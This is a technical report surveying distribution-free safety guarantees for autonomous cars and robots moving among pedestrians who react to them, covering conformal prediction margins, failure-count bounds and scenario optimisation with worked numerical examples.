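# Distribution-free safety guarantees for autonomous systems among agents that react to them

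## What the guarantee says and how a reaction can break it

A self-driving car at a crossing can predict a pedestrian's next few steps only roughly, so it usually keeps some extra distance from the predicted path. How much distance is enough depends on how large the prediction errors tend to be, and nobody knows their probability distribution. Distribution-free methods use a set of recorded or simulated runs to compute a distance that is enough with a chosen probability, say 90%, whatever the shape of that distribution. The only condition is that the runs and the new situation come from the same source.

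Pedestrians make that condition hard to meet because they react to how a car drives. A person will usually walk straight across if the car holds well back, but may hesitate, hurry or turn round if it creeps closer. So an engineer who uses the recorded runs to change how the car drives also changes how people walk in front of it, and the runs then describe behaviour that no longer occurs. Most safety guarantees in this field depend on the assumption that this does not happen.

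The car here is the *ego agent*, the machine whose controller the engineers design. The pedestrian is a *reactive agent*: a person, vehicle or robot outside their control whose behaviour depends on what the ego agent does. A *policy*, written π, is the rule or plan by which the ego agent chooses its actions, and an *episode* is one complete run of the ego agent among the others, from start to the end of a fixed horizon, such as the five seconds of one approach to the crossing. Each episode yields a *nonconformity score*, a number for how far reality fell from the prediction. For the pedestrian a natural score is the largest gap, at any moment t of the episode, between the predicted position ŷ(t) and the true position y(t):

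s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖.

The *margin* r is the radius by which the planner enlarges its prediction. *Coverage* is the probability that the true path stays within that radius of the prediction (s ≤ r).

The triangle inequality turns a coverage guarantee into a safety guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulate a car that must stay at least 0.8 metres from a pedestrian. Their planner keeps the car 0.8 + r metres from the pedestrian's predicted position at every step. If the pedestrian is within r metres of that prediction, the real distance is at least 0.8 metres, so 90% coverage gives at least 90% safety, provided that the planner can find such a path. Safety does not imply coverage, because a pedestrian who strays more than r metres from the prediction, but away from the car, is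 still at a safe distance.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to choose r is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace conformal prediction to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and the split version to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The procedure is short:

1. Fit the predictor on one set of episodes, and from then on leave it alone.
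2. Take N further episodes that played no part in the fitting (the *calibration set*) and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the error rate α that is tolerable, and set the margin to the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest of the 99 scores is half a metre, the margin is half a metre.

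The proof assumes only that the calibration episodes and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. With 99 calibration scores and no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. This happens exactly when the new score is below the 90th smallest calibration score. (If the new score has rank 90 or less, removing it from the list moves a larger score into 90th place. If it has rank 91 or more, removing it leaves the 90th score, which is smaller, in place.) Coverage is therefore at least 1−α, and without ties it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(N+1).

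The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictor. A bad predictor produces large scores, which widen the margin, but the coverage still holds. The calibration set needs to be separate from the training data because a predictor usually fits its training episodes better than new ones, so scores from the training episodes would make the margin too small.

The method also needs a minimum number of calibration episodes to give a useful margin. If k exceeds N, no calibration score is high enough and the margin is infinite, which is correct but useless. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for engineers of autonomous systems, gives the condition for a finite margin as N ≥ (1−α)/α. That means 9 episodes for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. A failure rate of one in a million requires 999,999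 episodes, which is one reason experiments in this literature tend to aim for 90% or 95%.

### On average, or for the data at hand

The 90% in the proof is an average over both the calibration set and the new episode. If many engineers each recorded their own 99 episodes, computed a margin from them, and tested it on one new episode, about 90% of the tests would succeed. An actual engineer records one calibration set and then runs a car for thousands of episodes with the resulting margin, which may succeed in fewer than 90% of them.

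The margin's true coverage depends on which calibration set was drawn. If the episodes are independent and the scores have no ties, the distribution of that coverage is known exactly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for N = 99 and α = 0.1 it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A true coverage of 87% is therefore not unusual, and about 46% of calibration sets give a margin that covers less than the nominal 90%.

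An engineer who wants better odds can ask for a *calibration-conditional guarantee*, which promises coverage of at least 1−α for the calibration set actually drawn, with probability at least 1−δ over such sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, stated the guarantee in this two-parameter form and showed that split conformal prediction satisfies it if the threshold is set at a somewhat higher score. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 99 episodes, his binomial condition requires the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The 94th would leave a 6% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives less than 90% coverage, slightly more than the 5% allowed.

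Vovk also gave a simpler but cruder correction, which is to run the ordinary procedure with α lowered by √(ln(1/δ)/2N). Later papers often use it, but it is conservative when samples are small. At N = 99 and δ = 0.05 the reduction is 0.123, which exceeds the permitted error rate of 0.1, so the procedure gives no finite margin. The margin first becomes finite at 170 episodes, and at 1,000 the reduction is 0.039. The calibration-conditional guarantee also requires the episodes to be independent, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

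Neither form guarantees coverage for a particular pedestrian. A margin with 90% coverage overall might cover 95% of adults and 60% of children. Vovk proved that when situations vary continuously, a distribution-free method that guarantees coverage for each one separately must usually return intervals of infinite length.

### When the pedestrian reacts

A reaction enters through the equation by which the pedestrian moves. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write it as

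y(t+1) = f(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t)),

where y is the pedestrian's state, x the car's state, u the car's control input (its steering and acceleration) and ν a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. The engineers know neither f nor the distribution of ν. If x and u had no influence, the equation would shrink to y(t+1) = f(y(t), ν(t)), and the episodes would have the same distribution whatever the car did.

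Planners based on conformal prediction have mostly assumed that the system's own behaviour does not affect how other agents move, and their designers have said so. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the car's control inputs and resulting trajectory do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. It argues that this holds approximately in many applications, such as when a car drives so conservatively that pedestrians have no reason to change their behaviour, and it leaves a thorough treatment of shifting distributions to later work. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) introduces a distribution D(x) that may depend on the system's trajectory x, but then assumes that it does not. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal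 Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) makes the same assumption and says that it prevents distribution shift and preserves coverage.

The defence by Lindemann and colleagues is a reasonable description of traffic when the car always drives with the same generous caution. It is weakest where calibration is most useful, because a tighter margin is meant to let the car drive closer to people, which gives them more cause to react.

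There are two ways to describe the reaction mathematically. One is to let the distribution of episodes, D(π), depend on the policy π. The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. The paper interprets the distribution as the result of an intervention, in which one sets the model's parameters and observes the data that follow. The map from models to distributions must stay fixed over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. At the crossing, this assumption allows pedestrians to respond to the car in any way, but it rules out their becoming bolder over the months as they learn that this type of car always brakes.

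The other description keeps the randomness fixed and lets only the response vary. Each episode starts with a random draw ω, representing everything about the pedestrian and the surroundings that the car does not influence: intentions, temperament, noise. An unknown function then turns ω and the policy π into a path. Ng and Jordan (2013) use this description in *PEGASUS* to search for good policies in simulation. They note that it is always available, because any random transition can be rewritten as a deterministic function of the current state, the action and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, a pedestrian might step back with probability 1/3 when the car is slow and 2/3 when it is fast. To reproduce these probabilities, we can draw a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and have the pedestrian step back from the slow car if p is at most 1/3 and from the fast car if p is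 at most 2/3. A pedestrian with p = 0.5 then walks on in front of a slow car and steps back from a fast one.

For any single policy the two descriptions give the same distribution of episodes. The second also makes a claim about what the same person would have done under another policy. That claim is partly a free choice, because many different functions reproduce the same D(π), but it lets us locate exactly where the conformal proof fails. The draws ω₁, …, ω₉₉ behind the calibration episodes and the draw ω₁₀₀ behind the new one are exchangeable whatever the policy. But the 99 calibration scores come from their draws under the old policy, and the hundredth comes from its draw under the new policy. Two different functions have produced the scores, so their ranks are no longer equally likely. In a simulator one could replay the same 99 draws under the new policy, as Ng and Jordan do, but on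 a real street each ω occurs once, under whichever policy the car was following.

Binny and Dixit (*Who Moved My Distribution?*, 2025) call the resulting change an *endogenous distribution shift* because it comes from inside the control loop, not from outside causes such as the weather or a new city. The rest of this report uses the term *policy-induced shift*.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that the car's policy depends on the margin r and on nothing else that varies, and that the score has a 90% quantile (the value it stays below in 90% of episodes) of

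T(r) = 1.0 − 0.25r metres, for r between 0 and 2.

The numbers are invented. The quantile falls as the margin grows because a car with a larger margin stays farther away and disturbs the pedestrian less, so the pedestrian stays closer to the predicted path. A margin r gives 90% coverage if it is at least as large as the quantile T(r) it produces, or r ≥ T(r).

The engineers begin with a cautious margin of r = 2 metres, the same first margin as in the running example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. At that margin, 90% coverage requires only T(2) = 0.5 metres, so the guarantee holds, but the car wastes a good deal of time. After many episodes the engineers calibrate, find that pedestrians stayed within 0.5 metres of the prediction 90% of the time, and set r = 0.5. The car now passes closer and the pedestrians react more, so 90% coverage requires a margin of T(0.5) = 0.875 metres, which is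 more than the 0.5 metres the car has.

More data would not have helped, because even infinitely many episodes at r = 2 would have given the engineers exactly 0.5 metres. A calibration-conditional correction would have added a small margin for sampling error, but there was no sampling error. The estimate was correct for the population of episodes at r = 2, but once the engineers acted on it, new episodes no longer came from that population.

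How far coverage falls depends on the whole distribution of deviations, not just one quantile. For example, suppose the deviation in an episode is ω·T(r)/0.9, with ω uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A person with ω = 0.7 strays 0.39 metres from the predicted path when r = 2 and 0.68 metres when r = 0.5. Only people with ω up to about 0.51 stay within the new margin, so coverage falls from the promised 90% to about 51%.

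Whether the guarantee holds also depends on the direction of the change. Binny and Dixit start from a controller with no margin, as is common when a team collects its first data. In the example, this would set the new margin at T(0) = 1.0 metre, but with that margin in use only T(1) = 0.75 metres is needed. The guarantee still holds, but the car keeps a larger margin than necessary. A reaction breaks coverage when it makes errors larger under the new policy than under the old one, by more than the new margin can absorb. In either case, an obvious response is to recalibrate under the new margin. A later section considers whether repeating this converges.

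Simulations confirm that the drop can be severe. In the car-and-pedestrian study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly as it gets closer, and the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. With a margin of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once on episodes without any reaction, coverage ended near zero against a target of 90%. A rule that allowed for the reaction settled near 0.78 metres and maintained 90% coverage. The test is harsh, since every simulated pedestrian reacts and the predictor never accounts for it. In the same team's second study, one quadcopter flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions, and a margin calibrated once led to no collisions. The researchers attribute this to the five quadcopters' training, which assumed cooperative neighbours, so a change in the sixth's policy altered their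 flight very little.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The car is safe with probability 90%" can mean at least three things once other people react to the car, and papers in this field do not always state which one they prove.

The guarantee can be a claim about one fixed policy. The engineers settle on π, run N episodes with it and calibrate on those. All the episodes, including the next one, come from D(π), so the conformal proof holds however strongly the pedestrians react. But the engineers have to run the N episodes before they know whether π is safe. With the evenly spread deviations above, the pedestrian would leave the margin in about 48 of 99 calibration episodes at r = 0.5. A simulator removes the danger, but simulated pedestrians may not react as real ones do. If the engineers change the policy in response to the results, they also have to calibrate again on new episodes. Binny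 and Dixit aim for this kind of guarantee. They look for a margin that produces no further shift, and the 90% guarantee applies to the policy with that final margin, not to the policies the car followed before reaching it.

The guarantee can be a claim about the long-run average of errors. Methods that adjust the margin while the system operates typically guarantee that the share of episodes (or of time steps) outside the margin approaches α. This average is taken over time, whereas the ordinary conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets. It also allows errors to be concentrated in some periods. Suppose the car spends 800 episodes at r = 2, where with the evenly spread deviations nobody leaves the margin, and 200 episodes at r = 0.5, where 49% do. The total is about 97 errors in 1,000 episodes, which is within 10% even though pedestrians in the 200 episodes faced a much higher error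 rate.

The guarantee can also be a claim about the next policy, before the car has tried it. An engineer about to lower the margin from 2 metres to 0.5 would most like to have this kind of guarantee, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require it in every round of their scheme. Data from the old policy alone cannot provide it. Suppose a second population of pedestrians ignores the car altogether, and their deviations have the same spread as those in the example but a 90% quantile of 0.5 metres at every margin. At r = 2 the two populations behave identically, so no statistical test on those episodes can tell them apart, however many episodes there are. At r = 0.5 the pedestrians who ignore the car stay within the margin 90% of the time, while those who react to it do so 51% of the time. Guaranteeing safety for the untried policy therefore requires an assumption about how strongly people react,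 such as an upper limit on how much their paths can change when the policy changes by a given amount.

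## Guarantees from sampled episodes: trials and scenario programs from 2006

Engineers can obtain a guarantee about one fixed policy π without predicting what pedestrians will do, by letting the car drive among real people under π and counting how often it comes too close to someone. This is the oldest distribution-free method, and the only one in this section whose guarantee stays valid however pedestrians react to the car.

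### Counting failures

Suppose the car completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. After 299 clean episodes, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policy fails in less than 1% of episodes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the general formula: n trials without failure put an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, on the failure rate. The bound is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Establishing a failure rate below one in a million would take almost three million clean episodes.

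A record with some failures supports a weaker bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying black-box learned policies, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution to find the highest failure rate compatible with the count. One failure in 299 episodes gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. To allow one failure and keep the 1% bound, engineers need 473 episodes, and they have to choose that number beforehand. If they keep adding episodes until the record looks good, a bad policy has more than a 5% chance of passing.

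Other agents' reactions don't invalidate the guarantee, because the trials and all later episodes under π come from the same distribution D(π). If the car's creeping makes a pedestrian panic, the failure count includes any failure that results. This way, the engineers also measure safety directly rather than coverage.

The bound requires independent episodes, but real trials often aren't independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, shared operators or continuous operation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, says that when testing whether a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, however many times the robot grasps each one. By the same reasoning, 299 passes in front of the same ten residents are closer to ten observations of pedestrians than to 299.

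The main drawback, as with any guarantee for one fixed policy, is that the engineers have to run the policy before they can get the guarantee. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% would on average first fail in its twentieth episode, with a real person present. If the engineers then change the policy, they have to start counting episodes again from zero.

Choosing among several policies costs more still. Suppose the engineers test 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1%. Any one of them has a 5% chance of a clean record over 299 episodes, so the chance that at least one of the 20 looks safe is about 64%. To keep the overall chance of such a mistake at 5%, the engineers can allow each candidate a twentieth of it, or 0.25%. They then need n with 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, which gives 597 episodes for each candidate and 11,940 altogether. They can pick any candidate with a clean record,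 for example the fastest, and the 1% bound still holds. (Candidates that fail early cost less, since the engineers can drop them at the first failure.)

An engineer can use fewer episodes by picking a favourite on whatever evidence is available and testing only that one on 299 new episodes. If it fails, a second attempt has to share the 5% with the first. An engineer who plans for two attempts from the outset needs 368 clean episodes in whichever one succeeds.

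Ranking policies by performance takes many trials too. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. It also describes a sequential test that saves up to 32% of the trials by letting researchers stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures finer than success or failure.

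Most of the episodes in the 20-candidate example are needed because pedestrians react to the car. If they ignored it, their paths would be the same under every candidate, so the engineers could record 597 episodes once and check all 20 candidates against them. The calculation allows this because it doesn't assume that each candidate meets different pedestrians. A thousand candidates would need only 986 recordings. When pedestrians react, the engineers have to collect a separate set of episodes for each candidate.

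### Optimising against sampled constraints

Adding up the risks of separate candidates no longer works when the engineers choose from a continuum, such as all plans described by ten accelerations. The *scenario approach* solves this problem for a large class of optimisation tasks. Calafiore and Campi introduced it in two papers from 2005 and 2006, according to *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009).

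Let θ be the plan, described by d numbers, and let ξ be a *scenario*, for example one pedestrian's path over the next four seconds. The plan is safe against that path if g(θ, ξ) ≤ 0, where g might be the required distance minus the actual one. The engineers would like the cheapest plan that is safe against every possible path, but there are infinitely many paths. They therefore draw N of them independently from the probability distribution P and find the cheapest plan θ* that is safe against all N. Its *violation probability* is the chance that a new path makes it unsafe:

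V(θ) = P{ξ : g(θ, ξ) > 0}.

The theorem says that V(θ*) is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the N paths, if N is large enough that

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d−1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i paths out of N. The tolerated risk ε corresponds to α in conformal prediction, and β corresponds to δ in the calibration-conditional guarantee. The distribution P can have any shape, and the engineers need not know it. But the cost and the constraints must be convex in θ, and the problem must have a unique solution (or a rule for breaking ties).

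Convexity here means that if two plans are both safe against a path, so is any mixture of them. It matters because the solution of a convex problem with d variables depends on at most d of the constraints, so at least N − d of the sampled paths could be removed without changing the plan. The plan is still safe against those paths, so they serve much like successful trials.

For d = 1, the sum has a single term, (1−ε)^N. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this gives N = 299, the same number of clean trials as before. Vovk's condition for picking the 95th smallest of 99 scores is the same sum with d = 5. All three methods use this calculation, but with different kinds of samples and for different decisions.

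Campi and colleagues also give an explicit bound that is easier to use than the sum:

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the explicit bound is 40 × (13.82 + 10), which rounds up to 953 paths. Solving the sum directly gives 643, so the explicit bound requires about 50% more paths. Much higher confidence requires relatively few extra paths, because the bound depends on β only through its logarithm. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the bound from 953 to 1,322. Lowering the risk ε from 5% to 0.5% requires ten times as many paths.

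The engineers can use all N paths to find the plan, without setting any aside for testing. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) also bounds the risk of missing a requirement that played no part in the design. For example, engineers who planned for a distance of 0.8 metres may want to know how often the same plan keeps 1.2 metres. They count the sampled paths against which the plan fails to keep 1.2 metres, add the paths that determined the plan, and get a bound from the total. The scenarios are still independent draws from a single unknown P, as in 2006.

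### When mixtures of safe plans are unsafe

Driving around a pedestrian is a non-convex problem because passing on either side may be safe, but the average of the two plans hits the pedestrian. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, show that in such problems more than d constraints can affect the solution, and in one of their examples every constraint does. The sample size therefore can't be fixed in advance from d alone.

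Their solution is to judge the risk afterwards. The engineers solve the problem, find a subset of k scenarios that would have produced the same plan on its own (the *support*), and compute

ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N · C(N, k))]^(1/(N−k)).

With probability at least 1 − β, the violation probability is at most this value. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 5.4% with a support of 6 scenarios and 7.7% with a support of 11. A plan that depends on many of the sampled paths gets a worse bound, much as a curve with many parameters deserves less trust than a straight line through the same points. The bound holds for any plan the algorithm returns, even one that is only locally optimal.

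Dropping convexity weakens the guarantee less than these figures suggest. The convex theorem for six variables would give about 2.5% with the same N and β. Garatti shows in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that the central results of "wait-and-judge" theory, which also assesses the risk after solving, remain valid without convexity. Carè and colleagues take a bound from this line of work that gives 3.1% for a support of 6, instead of 5.4%.

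Finding the support can be harder than finding the plan. In a convex problem, the support usually consists of the constraints that the plan only just satisfies. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that in a non-convex problem, a constraint can matter even if the final plan satisfies it with room to spare. The standard procedure therefore removes the scenarios one at a time and solves the problem again each time. With 1,000 scenarios, that means 1,000 extra optimisations, too many for a car that replans 20 times a second.

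### Planners that sample pedestrians' paths

Oscar de Groot and his co-authors at Delft University of Technology applied these ideas to robots that move among people. Their planners use *model predictive control* (MPC), in which the robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first action and plans again.

The earlier planner, by de Groot, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, looks three seconds ahead in 15 steps. For every step a perception module supplies a distribution of where each pedestrian may be. The planner then works as follows:

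1. It draws about 53,050 possible positions for each pedestrian at each step. (In the Gaussian case it draws them once, before the robot sets off, and then shifts and stretches them to fit each new prediction.)
2. It discards the 50 most extreme positions, so that a few outliers do not block the way, and the sample size allows for this.
3. It turns each remaining position into a straight line that the robot must not cross. The lines together enclose a polygon of free space.
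4. It finds the best path that stays inside the polygon at every step.

The polygon makes it possible to find the support, because only the lines on its boundary can affect the path. The researchers never found more than 20 such lines, so they could fix the number of samples before the robot moved. Since most positions lie well behind others, the planner could also discard about 95% of the samples beforehand.

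The planner limits the probability of a collision at each step to about 1.1%, with β = 10⁻⁶. Over the plan's 15 steps, these risks could add up to nearly 17%, although constant replanning makes the later steps less important.

The researchers simulated two, four and six pedestrians crossing a straight road, with 100 runs for each number. The scenario planner's highest collision probability for the first step was 0.034% under the predicted distribution. A planner that surrounded each pedestrian with an ellipse reached 14%, and one trained by reinforcement learning reached 86%. The scenario planner also reached the goal fastest, averaging 7.4 seconds among six pedestrians, compared with 8.3 and 8.7 for the others. Its calculations took up to 66 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between control updates. A wheeled robot then used the planner among two real pedestrians, predicting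 their movements by assuming constant velocity.

Two years later, *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) introduced Safe Horizon MPC, which samples whole paths instead of separate positions. Each scenario is a four-second future for all the pedestrians, and the planner limits the probability of colliding with any of them at any time during the plan. This avoids the double counting that comes from adding up the risks of individual steps, since a path that hits the robot at step 8 will often still overlap with it at step 9.

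With a risk limit of 5%, β = 0.01 and a support of at most 9, Safe Horizon MPC needs 1,237 sampled futures. The 2021 method would need 75,946 positions per step to divide the same 5% over 20 steps. To find the support quickly, Safe Horizon MPC solves a series of convex approximations and records every scenario that limits the solution in any of them. In a test on 250 small problems, this estimate was larger than the one from the slow procedure in 8 cases and smaller in 1. With 1,000 scenarios, the quick procedure took about 13% as long as the slow one.

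| Simulation (100 runs each) | Planner | Highest collision probability of a plan | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pedestrians | Gaussian, 5% per step | 12.7% | 5.3 s |
| 4 pedestrians | Safe Horizon MPC, 5% per plan | 1.1% | 5.6 s |
| 8 pedestrians | Gaussian, 5% divided over steps and pedestrians | 0.2% | 18.3 s |
| 8 pedestrians | Safe Horizon MPC, 5% per plan | 1.3% | 15.6 s |

The Gaussian planner in these comparisons uses the fact that the predicted positions follow a bell curve and limits each step's risk directly. It exceeded the 5% limit for the whole plan when each step was allowed 5% risk, and it was safe but slow when the 5% was divided among 20 steps and 8 pedestrians. Safe Horizon MPC stayed well below the limit in both settings.

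A further simulation shows that a guarantee for each plan may be a poor guide to the safety of a whole trip. Eight pedestrians could now suddenly turn and cross. Safe Horizon MPC had 3 collisions in 100 runs, although no single plan had a collision probability above 1.3%. The more cautious Gaussian planner had none. De Groot and colleagues explain that when a pedestrian turned towards the robot, the predictions changed between two rounds of planning, no feasible plan remained, and the robot froze. An 18-second trip at 20 plans per second involves about 360 plans, and the theorem covers each separately, given the prediction at that moment. With β = 0.01, it also allows an average of three or four of those plans to exceed the 5% limit.

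### Where the reaction gets in

Both planners draw their samples before they choose the path, so the pedestrians in the optimiser's 1,237 sampled futures behave the same whether the vehicle waits or creeps forward. The 2021 paper leaves interaction between robot and pedestrians to future work. The 2023 paper allows the predictor to include an expectation that people will step aside for the vehicle, but the probability distribution cannot depend on the variables being optimised. Replanning helps in practice because a pedestrian's reaction shows up in the next observation, but the guarantee doesn't cover that reaction.

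The experiments could not have revealed the problem. In the 2023 simulations, the researchers gave the planner the true distribution of the pedestrians' motion to test it without prediction errors. In a further demonstration with a simulated car, they modeled no interaction between the car and the pedestrians. For real pedestrians, the guarantee applies to the predicted distribution. De Groot and colleagues suggest using recorded paths instead of a prediction model to obtain a guarantee about true motion, but that works only if the pedestrians would have taken the same paths under the new plan.

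The theorem allows the plan θ to appear in the constraint g but not in the distribution P. If ξ is a path and pedestrians react to the plan, the paths come from a distribution P_θ that changes with θ. If engineers recorded the paths under an old plan θ₀, the theorem correctly bounds the risk of θ* if people still behaved as they did under θ₀, but not the risk once they react to θ*. Zhu and Han (2026) state the theorem in this form in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, for samples from one fixed reference decision, before they repeat the procedure in ways that a later section describes.

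There is a way to keep the theorem, which is to change what counts as a scenario. Instead of sampling the path, the engineers sample the draw ω behind it, the part of the episode that the car does not influence. The path is then F(ω, θ), where F describes how that pedestrian responds to the plan, and the constraint becomes

h(θ, ω) = g(θ, F(ω, θ)) ≤ 0.

The constraint now includes the pedestrians' reaction, which can depend on θ, and ω has the same distribution under every plan. The engineers have to replay the same ω under any plan the optimiser tries, so they need a simulator like Ng and Jordan's, which stores each pedestrian's random numbers and reuses them.

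In a control engineering example, Campi and colleagues (2009) sample 1,042 disturbances to a system and choose the controller that handles all of them best. They know how the system responds, so they can calculate the output for any controller from the sampled disturbances. Outputs recorded under an old controller would not show how a new one would perform, because the output depends on the controller as well as the disturbance.

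The hypothetical pedestrians from the previous section show how much replay can matter. Each pedestrian's deviation was ω·T(r)/0.9, where T(r) = 1.0 − 0.25r and ω was spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the engineers draw 299 pedestrians, the largest ω is 0.997, and they want the smallest margin that covers all 299.

- If they use paths recorded at r = 2, the largest deviation is 0.55 metres, so they set r = 0.55. At that margin people react more strongly, and only about 58% of them stay within it.
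- If they replay the same 299 draws under every margin, they need r ≥ 0.997 × (1.0 − 0.25r)/0.9 for the most erratic pedestrian. The smallest such margin is 0.87 metres, and 99.7% of people stay within it.

In both cases the theorem guarantees at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, but only the second guarantee applies to how people behave at the new margin.

This example is convex because the reaction is a straight line in r, which real reactions rarely are. A pedestrian may walk on in front of a car that waits, stop for one that creeps, and run from one that accelerates, so a mixture of two safe plans can be unsafe even on a road with only one way past. Replay therefore usually requires using the non-convex theory and counting the support after solving. With a finite list of candidates, simple counting is enough, and 597 replayed draws are sufficient for all 20 policies, as they would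 be if nobody reacted.

### How closely simulated people react like real ones

A guarantee obtained by replay applies to the simulator, because its programmers wrote F and its random number generator supplies ω. If, for the chosen plan, the simulator's probability of every event is within τ of the real probability, then the real risk is at most ε + τ. Running a million simulated episodes can make ε tiny but does not reduce τ. Because the optimiser selects plans that do well in the simulator, it may favour those for which the simulated people are more accommodating than real people would be.

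The most widely used measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo. A simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the score, which runs from 0 to 1, as reflecting how probable the recorded future is under the simulated ones, in terms of speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road.

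Learned simulators do better on this measure than hand-written rules. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 challenge for SUMO, which moves vehicles by explicit formulas, and places it below the best learned models. On the 2025 leaderboard, the learned simulator TrajTok scored 0.785 overall, with 0.92 for position on the road, 0.81 for interaction and 0.49 for speeds and accelerations. The organisers changed the scoring between the two years, so the totals are only roughly comparable. Real people in the same situation do different things, so even a perfect simulator would spread its probability over several futures and score below 1, which means the scores can't be read as percentages of realistic behaviour.

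None of them measures τ either. The score compares simulated traffic with what happened around the car as it drove its recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) observes that most existing benchmarks predict the automated car and its neighbours together, so they test whether the scene stays close to the recording, not what happens when the car departs from it. Some studies show a few examples of vehicles responding to an altered car but don't measure the responses systematically. *ReactSim-Bench* proposes a benchmark for doing so. Both this test and the guarantee are difficult because the recordings contain each person's response to only one path of the car.

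Higher scores may therefore do little to help establish a safety guarantee. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a traffic simulator with the challenge's realism score as the reward, which is a sensible way to make simulated traffic resemble recorded traffic. But if the recorded cars never crept forward, two simulators could earn the same score and differ completely in how their pedestrians respond to a car that does.

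A more cautious approach uses simulation to reduce the number of real trials without eliminating them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to draw valid conclusions about a robot's real performance from a few real trials and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes one such method, which runs some trials both in reality and in simulation and uses the differences to correct the simulated average. The method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the paired results agree closely and none when they are unrelated. Engineers still have to run the real trials with the policy they want to certify.

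## Conformal margins around predicted trajectories, 2020 to 2024

A scenario planner protects the car against pedestrian paths generated by a model, so its guarantee is invalid if the model is wrong. Conformal prediction avoids this by measuring how far a neural network's forecasts miss on held-out recordings. The guarantee then holds even for a poor network, as long as the people around the car behave like those in the recordings.

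Researchers built several planners on this idea between 2020 and 2024. In 2024, some of these researchers also explained why the guarantee should weaken only slightly if other road users respond to the car.

### What "reactive" meant in 2020

In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) plan the motion of an automated car on a highway. "Reactive" describes the other drivers, whose next move depends on the traffic around them, but it does not imply that the guarantee covers drivers who respond to the automated car's plan.

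The method predicts a set of possible manoeuvres for each vehicle. The researchers cut more than 140,000 three-second pieces of driving from recordings of US Highway 101 and found 17 typical manoeuvres such that every piece was close to one of them. A neural network uses the positions of the neighbouring vehicles to give each manoeuvre a score between 0 and 1. The planner tries to avoid every manoeuvre whose score reaches a threshold.

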